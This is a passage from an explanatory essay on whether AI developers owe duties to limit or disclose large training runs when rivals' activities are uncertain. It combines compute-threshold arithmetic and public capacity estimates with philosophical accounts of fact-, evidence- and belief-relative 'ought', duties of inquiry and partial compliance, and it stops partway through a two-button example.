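# Duties to limit or disclose large AI training runs when rivals' activities are uncertain

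## Large training runs and what rivals can hide

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023, governments and researchers have proposed duties to limit the size of such runs or disclose them. In practice, uncertainty about rivals makes these duties difficult to set or accept. A developer with enough chips for a run above 10^26 operations can start it now, wait, or announce it, but does not know which of these its rival is doing. Governments face the same uncertainty about one another when they decide whether to restrain developers on their own territory.

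A wrong guess about a rival's training runs can do harm in either direction. If the rival is keeping its runs below an agreed or proposed limit, or delaying them, starting a large run may undo a restraint that served both sides. If the rival is already training, the developer may lose its position by waiting, without making anyone safer. States may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust others to do the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

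### Counting the operations

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is roughly a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform in bulk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOPS, also written FLOP/s, is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips can perform each second. Some proposals limit both the total operations in a run and the speed of a cluster.

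Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to calculate a training run's total compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they reach in practice (utilisation), and the running time. The parameter-based method uses the model's design and training data. For an ordinary dense language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations (FLOP) to train.

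The hardware method can be used to estimate how many chips a 10^26 FLOP run needs. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, delivers about 10^15 operations a second at peak. At 40% utilisation that drops to 4 × 10^14, so 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. To cross 10^26 FLOP within that time, a rival would need somewhat more than 10,000 H100s.

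Most large developers use a mixture of chips, so analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The 100,000 chips used in the 29-day run are about 0.6% of that.

### Why rules use compute as a trigger

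Compute means computing power or the total computation used for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that gives more scrutiny to those above a fixed value of some quantity, such as training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard. The treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

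The main advantage of basing a duty on compute is timing, because nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, but Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the compute before development begins. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, the duty falls on those best able to bear it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that frontier training needs large numbers of chips, which can't be copied the way data and algorithms can. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

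The number of training runs above a fixed threshold changes over time. In 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* still expected that only a few companies would be able to carry out a frontier run, once or twice a year. Grok-3, released in February 2025, is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Based on current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### What the count misses

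Compute is only one input to a model's abilities, and better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from fewer operations. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. If such improvements halve the compute needed each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, well under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

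The size of a model or its training run is already an unreliable guide to its ability. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the further training that follows the main pre-training stage. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models, and that some people suspect its algorithms were weaker. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers carefully pruned and selected its data.

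A developer can also exploit the gap on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes from Pistillo and Villalobos four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation each time the model answers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, since reinforcement learning (training by reward) and computation at the time of use have both become more important. *Beyond Training* notes that no threshold now in force attaches a duty to computation at the time of use.

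A training threshold is still useful, but for fewer purposes. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and advise against using it to mark a fixed level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. If models below the threshold become dangerous, a rival can comply with the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent.

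### Five things that may be unknown about a rival

"We don't know what they are doing" can refer to quite different gaps in knowledge.

A rival can hide whether it is doing a large training run at all. Even when a data center is in plain view, outsiders may not be able to tell what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. According to figures cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Runs at hidden sites are even harder to detect.

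The size of a run determines whether it crosses the limit. A developer may know that its rival is training a model but have no idea whether the run will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Two training runs of equal size can differ in the precautions taken, such as how well the developer guards the model against theft or what tests it does during training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found only four that evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release.

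A rival's intentions are harder to read than any of these. From outside, a rival that is idle because its new data centre is late looks the same as one that is holding back on principle, but the first will start training once the data centre opens.

The last uncertainty is how a rival would react to the developer's own move. If the developer announces a pause, the rival might pause too or try to pull ahead. Inspectors cannot measure this reaction as they might measure a finished run, because it depends on a choice the developer has yet to make, and the rival itself may not have decided how to respond.

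Evidence that fills one of these gaps can leave the others open. For example, a perfect meter on every chip would measure the size of a training run but reveal almost nothing about a rival's intentions.

### Four kinds of obligation

A duty to limit a training run requires the developer to keep it below a stated size or delay it. The developer can comply without disclosing anything, so a rival learns nothing from this duty alone.

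The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one version of a duty to disclose, in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers confirm the notice before granting access to the chips.

Verification goes a step beyond declaration by letting others check a declaration against evidence that does not depend on trusting the party that made it. Without verification, a declaration influences a rival only to the extent that the rival already trusts the declarer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing compute rule has an independent technical means of confirming that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed all the runs they should.

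The remaining obligation is to find out what others are doing. A party tempted to say "we assumed they were racing" must make some effort to replace that assumption with an estimate.

A limit deprives the developer of a model it wanted, disclosure and checking put secrets at risk, and inquiry takes analysts' time. Because these burdens differ, a rule-maker can impose one duty without the others. For example, a developer that is free to start a training run may still have to announce it.

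### Credence, expected value and Bayes' rule

Three ideas from probability let an agent act sensibly under uncertainty. A market trader's daily decision can illustrate them. Each morning she must decide whether to hire an awning for £20. If it rains and her stall is uncovered, she loses £160 of stock.

Her credence in rain is how probable she thinks rain is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Say it is 0.3. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Going without the awning has an expected loss of 0.3 × £160, which is £48. That is more than £20, so she hires the awning, although it probably won't rain.

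She can use Bayes' rule to revise a credence when evidence comes in. Her barometer falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 mornings like this one, 30 lead to rain, and the barometer falls on 24 of them. The other 70 stay dry, and it falls on 14 of those. So when it falls, rain follows in 24 cases out of 38, and her credence should rise to about 0.63. When it holds steady, rain follows in 6 cases out of 62, or about 0.10. Her expected loss without the awning is then about £15, so she can save the £20. The barometer is useful because of the gap between 80% and 20%, since a fall that was equally common before wet and dry days would give her no reason to change her credence.

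Suppose a developer has a single rival and a credence of 0.6 that the rival is holding back. The remaining 0.4 covers every way the rival might be going ahead. These figures cover only whether the rival has a training run over the limit, not precautions or what the rival would do if the developer moved first.

### How little is public

Published figures could change that 0.6, but hardly any exist for the models that matter most. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run. The developers whose models probably used the most compute revealed the least about it. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.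 Outsiders would need these numbers for the two counting methods.

Outsiders can still estimate a model's training compute when the inputs needed to calculate it are missing. Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate "speculative". The range includes values on both sides of the 10^26 threshold, so the best public estimate doesn't establish whether the run crossed it.

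In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, someone would have finished a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP within about a year of Grok 4. Estimates of the compute used to train newer models are mostly informal guesses.

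Estimates of total capacity are better, though only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, in units of electrical power. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. The last column converts the median estimate using the earlier method, at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP with every chip on one run |
|---|---|---|---|
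| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.7 |

No developer would put its whole fleet on one run, so the last column gives minimum times. But even with a tenth of its fleet, each of the five could pass 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks. A rival's capacity for such a run is therefore weak evidence that it is doing one.

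A developer can learn little from a rival's silence about whether the rival is holding back. Suppose a rival that is going ahead would publish no compute figure 95% of the time, and one that is holding back would publish none 90% of the time, because it has some reason to advertise its restraint. If the developer's credence that its rival is holding back starts at 0.60, Bayes' rule lowers it only to 0.59 when the rival publishes nothing.

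## Whether a duty depends on what the agent can know

Suppose a developer holds back from a large training run because it thinks it 60% likely that its only rival is holding back too. A year later it learns that the rival was training all along. In one sense the developer made the wrong choice, but it reasoned sensibly from what it knew. Anyone who sets a duty to limit training runs, or later judges whether a developer met it, has to decide whether the duty depends on what the rival was actually doing or on what the developer could know about it.

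To keep the cases simple, assume that holding back is better if the rival is also holding back, and that going ahead is better if it isn't.

### Three senses of "ought"

A fact-relative duty is what an agent ought to do given all the facts, known or not. An evidence-relative duty is what it ought to do given the evidence available to it, and a belief-relative duty is what it ought to do if its actual beliefs were true. The terms come from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*. According to *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine, he defines all three senses of "wrong" using one ordinary sense, which seems to mean roughly "mustn't be done". For instance, an act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the evidence gives decisive reasons to believe and those beliefs were true.

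The senses of "ought" can conflict in a single decision. Suppose the rival is secretly training, but all the evidence available to a careful observer indicates that it has stopped. The developer's chief executive is sure the rival is training, but only because he dislikes its founder. The developer ought to go ahead given either the facts or its beliefs, but it ought to hold back given the evidence.

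Parfit's definition is hard to apply when the evidence supports a credence of 0.6, because such evidence doesn't give an agent decisive reason to believe either that the rival is holding back or that it isn't. In such cases the evidence-relative duty has to depend on the probabilities themselves.

Older writing distinguishes an objective "ought" from a subjective one. The objective "ought" is the fact-relative one, but "subjective" has had more than one meaning. Hansson (2010), in *Objective or Subjective ‘Ought’?*, uses it for what depends on the agent's beliefs. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an early manuscript, uses it for what depends on what the agent has reason to believe, which he later called evidence-relative. The belief of the chief executive above would excuse him under Hansson's definition but not under Parfit's. Neither usage concerns whether morality itself is objective.

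### Ten miners and three floodgates

The best-known argument that duty cannot depend on the facts alone is a rescue case, which Parfit's manuscript credits to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out where the men are, and the evidence makes each shaft equally likely. The last column of the table is based on these even odds.

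| Gate closed | Saved if the men are in shaft A | Saved if the men are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Later versions usually drop the third gate and let the rescuer block either shaft or neither. Schwarz's *Should you rescue the miners?* gives a version in which one miner dies if the rescuer blocks neither, so the numbers are the same as in the version with three gates.

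Almost everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to close Gate 3. Yet wherever the men are, closing one of the other gates would save all ten. The rescuers therefore know that closing Gate 3 is not the best act on the facts. In most decisions people only risk being objectively wrong, but the rescuers are certain of it and are still right to close Gate 3.

The case also defeats the plausible rule of doing whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Gate 1 has an even chance of being the best gate to close and Gate 3 has no chance, so a rescuer following the rule would close Gate 1 and accept an even chance of ten deaths. The rule fails because it leaves out how bad an act's outcome is when the act turns out not to be the best one. Parfit instead ranks acts by their expected goodness, meaning the expected value of their good and bad effects. If the rescuers' credence that the men are in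 shaft A is *p*, closing Gate 1 saves 10*p* men on average, which is six when *p* is 0.6 and exceeds the nine saved by closing Gate 3 only when *p* is above 0.9.

If there is a 60% chance that the developer's rival is holding back, restraint is more likely to be right on the facts. But the right choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be and on whether the developer has an option like Gate 3, such as a smaller run, that is never best and never disastrous.

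### The doctor and the objectivists

Some philosophers hold that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts alone. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, calls them objectivists. He names G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson among them, and cites a more recent defence by Graham that covers only moral obligation. He opens with an example that shows the appeal of their position. A doctor has two treatments for a fatal disease. After careful study she concludes that treatment A will cure her patient and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Objectivists hold that she ought to give B, because B is the cure. People normally assume that what they are thinking about is independent of what they think about it. Objectivists see no reason to treat questions of duty differently, so they accept that a well-justified belief about one's duty can be false.

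Perspectivists hold that she ought to give A. Some, including H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, say duty depends on what the agent believes. Others, including Michael Zimmerman and Kiesewetter, say it depends on the agent's evidence.

Frank Jackson's version of the doctor case is much harder for objectivists to answer than the previous case, where the two camps might seem to disagree only about how to describe a tragedy. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Objectivists have to say that she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, even though, as far as she can tell, each has a 50% chance of killing him.

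Objectivists usually reply by separating duty from blame. They agree that Jill would deserve blame for gambling with B or C, and that giving A is the reasonable thing to do, but they deny that she therefore *ought* to give A.

Kiesewetter thinks this reply leaves out what a person needs from the word "ought" when deciding what to do. Moore assumed that people could guide themselves by their justified beliefs about their objective duty, but Jill justifiably believes that giving A is definitely not her objective duty. The problem is worse if, as most philosophers accept, a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. An objectivist Jill believes that she ought not to give A, so to be rational she must intend not to give it, which leaves only the two treatments that might kill. Kiesewetter regards this as decisive. It is at least a strong reason not to write obligations in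 purely fact-relative terms, because the people under them would face Jill's problem whenever they did not know the facts.

One response is to accept that such people have no guidance. *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* argues that in these cases we cannot know what we ought to do, that any way of deciding is objectively arbitrary, and that philosophers should give up the subjective "ought". It also rejects Graham's diagnosis that the miners puzzle comes from confusing acting rightly with being blameless. But if every decision under ignorance is arbitrary, closing Gate 3 is no better than closing Gate 1, which few people will believe. The position would also give a regulator no basis for asking anything of a developer that can't observe its rival.

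### The argument from advice

The best argument for objectivism concerns advice from someone who knows more than the agent. Suppose a colleague who knows that drug C is the cure walks into Jill's surgery. He would naturally tell her that she ought to give C. But if Jill's duty depends on her evidence, and her evidence still favours A, his statement appears to be false. Perspectivists therefore seem committed to saying that a well-informed adviser cannot truthfully give the only good advice there is, a difficulty objectivists avoid. Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* quotes Thomson, who said that when people asked her for moral advice, she took her job to be finding out what was the case, and not merely what they believed.

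An early answer, from Prichard and Ross, is that the adviser's statement becomes true because he makes it. Once he has spoken, Jill's evidence favours C. A later defender of the idea compared the statement to telling a driver "You want to go left at the light", which doesn't report what the driver already wants. Kiesewetter objects that the statement is still false when the adviser makes it, and that Jill wanted a true answer to her question.

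Another answer is that the adviser uses "ought" differently, to mean what Jill should do relative to *his* evidence. In that case, he and Jill don't actually disagree. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane point out, however, that if Jill has just said that she ought to give A, the adviser can contradict her, and she can take it back and say that he is right.

Kiesewetter himself argues that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence she has when she acts, rather than the evidence she has when someone makes a judgment about her duty. The colleague can truthfully say that Jill ought to give C, because she will know what he knows by the time she acts. This view also fits how people talk about themselves. If Jill knew that others in the building could identify the cure, she would say that she didn't yet know what she ought to do, rather than that she ought to give A.

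Critics have tested this answer with advisers whose information never reaches the agent. If the colleague is out of earshot, Kiesewetter holds that Jill ought to give A, and that the colleague should agree, however much he regrets it. On Kiesewetter's view, if Jill hears the colleague but has good grounds to distrust him, she lacks sufficient evidence that C is the cure and ought to give A. If she distrusts him without good grounds, she already has the evidence and is refusing to use it, so she ought to give C even though she doesn't believe it is the cure.

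This distinction applies almost unchanged to rival developers. A rival that truthfully announces it has stopped a large run is in the colleague's position, because it knows a fact that the developer needs. If the developer has good reason to doubt the announcement, perhaps because the rival has misled it before, the announcement may do little to change what the developer ought to do. But if the rival has backed the announcement with sound evidence and the developer dismisses it out of habit, the developer ought to act as if it had believed the announcement.

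The perspectivist account of advice is still odd in one respect. If the colleague had kept quiet, Jill would have concluded that she ought to give A, and she would have been right. So it is unclear how his speaking up helps her answer the question of what she ought to do. Kiesewetter concedes that in a sense it doesn't. But people who deliberate also care about the good they are trying to achieve, in Jill's case the patient's health, and better information serves that aim. A conscientious person still aims at what is in fact good, even though the facts do not settle what she ought to do. This seems right, although it restores some of the support for objectivism that the earlier argument removed.

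### Two questions that both have answers

Other philosophers doubt that we have to choose between these views. Sepielli's *Subjective and Objective Reasons* introduces their position with an example from American football, where professional teams take turns picking new players in a draft. Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest quarterbacks ever, was only the 199th pick in the 2000 draft. The San Francisco 49ers had instead picked Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played a regular-season down for them. It seems natural to say both that they should have picked Brady and that, given what anyone could have known, they were right to pick Carmazzi.

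Sepielli calls people who accept both statements Dividers, and people who think one of them must be the real answer Debaters. On his account, what I subjectively ought to do is my best try at doing what there is objective reason to do. This explains why Jill doesn't experience a conflict between two duties. When she concludes that she ought to give drug A, she has already taken into account that A is certainly not the best option for her patient, so there is no further question about which "ought" to obey.

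Debaters can reply that some practical matters seem to depend on whether an act was wrong, full stop. If I wronged you, I may owe you an apology or compensation, and a third party may be entitled to stop me. The Divider answers by asking directly who ought to apologise, compensate or step in, without first settling whether the act was wrong in that sense.

One problem for dividers is that there is no obvious limit to the number of senses. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine considers whether a single sense would be enough if people added phrases such as "given only what she knew", but concludes that such phrases are hard to understand. For example, a promise normally creates a duty, but only if the person made it freely, so one can't say what she ought to do given *only* that she promised. The article ends without a satisfactory solution.

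The Divider's position seems the most workable for obligations about training runs, because a regulator has to ask both whether the developer behaved properly, which depends on the evidence, and what has to be put right, which depends on what happened. Hansson uses the example of an indecisive terrorist to argue that a claim about what someone subjectively ought to do can be true when the matching objective claim is neither true nor false. A rival that has not decided how to respond to a pause may be a case of this kind. There may be no fact yet about its response for a fact-relative duty to depend on, but the developer can still have good or bad evidence about what the rival is likely to do.

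### Knowing part of what is best

Muñoz and Spencer argue that people should not always do what they know they objectively ought to do. Even those who accept that duty depends on the agent's evidence tend to assume the opposite. The argument has a practical lesson for anyone who writes rules.

In a larger version of the rescue, a hundred miners are in shaft A, but you think they are equally likely to be in shaft B. Blocking the right shaft saves all of them, blocking the wrong one drowns all of them, and blocking neither lets ten die. Given your evidence, you should block neither, because that saves 90 for certain, while blocking either shaft saves an expected 50.

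Muñoz and Spencer then add a principle called upward monotonicity. If you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, you ought to do the other as well. For example, someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. In the rescue, you know that your objective duty is to block whichever shaft the miners are in, A or B. Either act entails blocking a shaft, so you know for certain that you objectively ought to block a shaft. Yet you plainly shouldn't block one.

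Much of the support for the principle comes from how people use words of obligation. If you don't have to wear a tie or a scarf, it follows that you don't have to wear a tie, and linguists take this pattern as a sign that "have to" is upward monotonic. The main objection is a case from Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to accept and write, but that it is not true that he ought to accept.

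Actualists, who judge an option by what would really happen if the agent took it, can use the same reasoning against Muñoz and Spencer. Suppose that if you blocked a shaft, you would in fact pick the empty one. Blocking a shaft would then kill a hundred people, and it is strange to say that you objectively ought to do it. Since you don't know which shaft you would pick, you don't know that you ought to block one, and the puzzle disappears. Muñoz and Spencer respond that the objective "ought" concerns what you should do with full knowledge, and with full knowledge you would block the right shaft. An actualist will answer that you don't have full knowledge, and that giving it to you changes the situation. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "ought", and neither side thinks you should block a shaft.

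Partial knowledge is useful when one choice is better however the unknown part turns out, as a companion case shows. A hundred climbers are stuck in one of two caves, and again the odds look even. If a rescue team goes to the right cave first, it will find everyone alive. If it goes to the wrong one first, it will reach the climbers after 50 have died. In either case, ten more will die on the way down unless the team has brought snowmobiles. The leader doesn't know where to send the team, but he knows he should send the snowmobiles, because they save ten lives either way.

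On the assumption made at the start of this section, a developer knows that it objectively ought to do whatever its rival is doing. This doesn't help it decide what to do, just as knowing that you should block a shaft doesn't tell you which one. But if guarding its model against theft is worth doing whether or not the rival is training, the developer should do it now, as the rescue leader should send the snowmobiles.

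Schwarz goes further and denies that people can have a duty to do something they don't know how to do. Suppose someone could prevent a tragedy by opening a safe but doesn't know the combination. Schwarz agrees with an earlier writer that it isn't true that this person ought to open the safe, even judging by the facts rather than by what the person knows. Roughly, he thinks a duty has to concern an act that the agent can be sure of performing just by deciding to perform it. An obligation to "match the restraint of competitors" would fail that test for any developer that can't see what its competitors are doing. Obligations to keep runs below 10^26 FLOP or to file a notice before starting a run would pass.

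### The duty to find out

Developers can do a good deal to affect how much they know, and they benefit from some kinds of ignorance. The discussion so far has left this out by treating an agent's evidence as fixed.

A belief-relative standard creates the wrong incentive. A developer that wanted to train would be free to do so as long as it believed that its rival was racing, and it could protect that belief by never checking. Conversely, a government that would rather not pay for a large computing programme may find it easy to believe that its rivals have lost interest. Kiesewetter points out that on such a view an agent can escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth, even with overwhelming evidence for it, and Parfit says that an agent's unreasonable beliefs "cannot justify his acts".

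If duty depends on the evidence an agent has when it acts, rather than on its beliefs, a developer could still limit its duties by collecting no evidence. Kiesewetter notes that on such a view an agent could even destroy evidence to reach a clear-cut conclusion. Defining "available evidence" therefore requires a standard of inquiry. Kiesewetter proposes that what an agent ought to do later depends on the evidence it *would* have by then if, from now on, it looked for evidence as it ought to.

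This demands less than having the best evidence anyone could obtain. Suppose Jill must choose a drug by tomorrow. Everything she knows suggests spending the evening in the library, so she does, but she finds nothing. A former colleague had discovered the answer days before and would have told her if she had called, but she had no reason to think of him. Kiesewetter thinks Jill searched as she should have and ought to give drug A. A developer that made the checks a careful developer would make, but missed something that only luck would have turned up, is in the same position.

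The proposal seems to lead to a regress, since the duty to inquire might itself depend on a further inquiry into how to inquire. Kiesewetter answers that there is no time for a regress, because whether the agent should start inquiring *now* depends on the evidence the agent has now.

How much an agent should investigate depends on the time and risk involved. In the ten-miner case, rescuers who learned where the men were would save ten instead of nine. If searching for that information risked letting the water arrive first and drown everyone, it would be worthwhile only if the risk was below 10%, since a 90% chance of saving ten is no better than saving nine for certain. For a developer, investigating usually takes some analysts' time and a short delay, which is small compared with the cost of the run it is about to start.

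Timing also determines where the fault lies. Suppose a month of work would have shown the developer that its rival had stopped, and the developer had good reason to do that work but didn't. A month before the launch, it was true that the developer ought to hold back on launch day. By launch day it is too late to find out, and the available evidence may support going ahead. Someone who examines only the final decision may therefore find nothing wrong with it, because the failure was not investigating during the month before. Ignorance that results from such a failure is culpable, so a judge has to ask what the developer did before it decided, as well as what it knew at the time.

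It is harder to establish what a company knew than what a doctor knew. If an analyst wrote a memo that never reached the board, it is unclear what "the developer" believed or what evidence it had. Parfit holds that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so on his view we would have to find out who saw the memo. A rule can avoid some of this difficulty by treating whatever the staff knew as evidence the company had. That seems fair, because the company controls how information moves inside it, and any other rule would reward a board for not hearing from its analysts.

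### Developers that guessed wrong

An act can be wrong given the facts without anyone being to blame for it. Parfit mentions the claim that Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly in having a child. People find this absurd because they think it blames the parents, but it means only that having the child would have been wrong if the parents had known the consequences, which they couldn't. He thinks blame should depend on what the agent had reason to believe. The table applies his view, with Kiesewetter's standard of inquiry, to four developers. "Good evidence" means evidence strong enough to make the choice right given the stakes.

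| What the developer did | What the rival was doing | Verdict on the facts | Verdict on the evidence | Verdict on its beliefs | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back, on good evidence that the rival had stopped | Training | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Ran ahead, on good evidence that the rival was training | Holding back | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Ran ahead, sure that the rival was training; a proper inquiry would have indicated that it had stopped | Holding back | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes |
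| Ran ahead, sure that the rival was training; a proper inquiry would have indicated that it had stopped | Training | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes |

Objectivists say the developers that acted on good evidence failed to do what they ought to but have an excuse, while perspectivists such as Kiesewetter say they did what they ought to and were unlucky. Both can agree that nobody deserves blame, so a regulator deciding whether to punish the developers doesn't need to settle the dispute.

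The dispute matters more once the developer has acted. A developer that went ahead with its run on good but misleading evidence, while its rival was holding back, has undone a restraint that served both sides. The rival may reasonably want some repair even if it accepts that the developer acted in good faith. Objectivists can easily explain such a claim, while perspectivists need a separate reason for it. In any case, what the developer ought to do changes when its evidence does. If it learns on the tenth day of a 29-day run that its rival has stopped, its good evidence from before the launch justifies the first ten days but not the remaining nineteen.

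The two developers that didn't inquire are harder to treat consistently, because they made the same choice for the same bad reason but only one was wrong about its rival. On what Parfit calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on the harm someone actually does, while on the Kantian View it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. Parfit accepts the Kantian View but admits that people's reactions tend to follow the Causal View. For example, a parent who has left a baby in the bath and runs upstairs to check may feel that how badly he has behaved depends on what he finds. Parfit thinks we should try to correct such reactions. If he is right, the developer whose careless guess came true is as much to blame as the one whose guess was false, and a regulator that investigated only after a guess proved false would miss the first developer.

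## What is owed when others may not do their part

Suppose the developer has made every inquiry it should, and still thinks it only 60% likely that its rival is holding back. If it had to show restraint regardless of the other 40%, it might lose its position for nothing. But if any doubt were enough to release it, the duty would never apply, because some doubt always remains. Philosophers treat the problem as one of partial compliance. *Partial Compliance Theory*, a chapter for The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics, counts cases where people might not comply as part of the subject, along with cases where they don't.

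### Hobbes on wanting peace and acting on it

A conditional duty applies only if others act, or are likely to act, in a stated way. The classic account is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes "laws of nature", rules such as keeping agreements and accepting others as equals, that reason recommends to anyone who wants to survive. In chapter 15, he argues that people must always want these laws to take effect but need not always act on them. A person who was modest and kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. The laws cannot require this, because their purpose is to preserve life.

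The exemption does not cover someone who has enough security that others will observe the laws. In Hobbes's view, such a person is seeking war if he still breaks them. The inward duty requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour", which is more than a vague preference for peace. Hobbes thinks a person can violate this duty even by a lawful act, if he believes the act is unlawful.

Hobbes's reason applies when nobody else complies and ruin is certain. It is less clear what follows when compliance is uncertain, though he plainly thinks doubt is dangerous in itself. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War likewise lasts as long as people are known to be disposed to fight and there is "no assurance to the contrary". Even those happy to live within modest bounds have reason to strike first, since they can't tell who else is content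 to do so. Hobbes thought kings, with their forts, guns and spies, were always in this position towards one another.

Hobbes argues that when no common power can enforce an agreement and both sides are to perform later, any reasonable suspicion makes it void. But the suspicion must come from something that happened after the agreement, such as a new sign that the other side doesn't intend to perform. His reason is that a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot release him from the promise.

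Under this rule, the same level of confidence in a rival can excuse a developer before an agreement but not after it. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival will hold back at 0.6. Hobbes would probably not require a developer that has promised nothing to hold back, because 0.6 is hardly the security he has in mind. But if the two developers agreed to hold back when each already put the other's compliance at 0.6, and nothing has changed since, the remaining doubt doesn't excuse either from keeping the agreement. Hobbes isn't entirely consistent about this, because he also says that the cause of fear can't be removed until there is a power to compel performance, which seems to make every such agreement invalid from the start. The rule about new evidence is more useful to rivals drafting an agreement, because without it either could leave by citing a doubt it had when it signed.

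### Two people and two buttons

Hobbes was concerned with people who put their own survival first. Uncertainty can also stop people who want exactly the same thing from getting it. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) gives an example in which Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers in the table give the value of the whole outcome, so the two have no conflict of interest.

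| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

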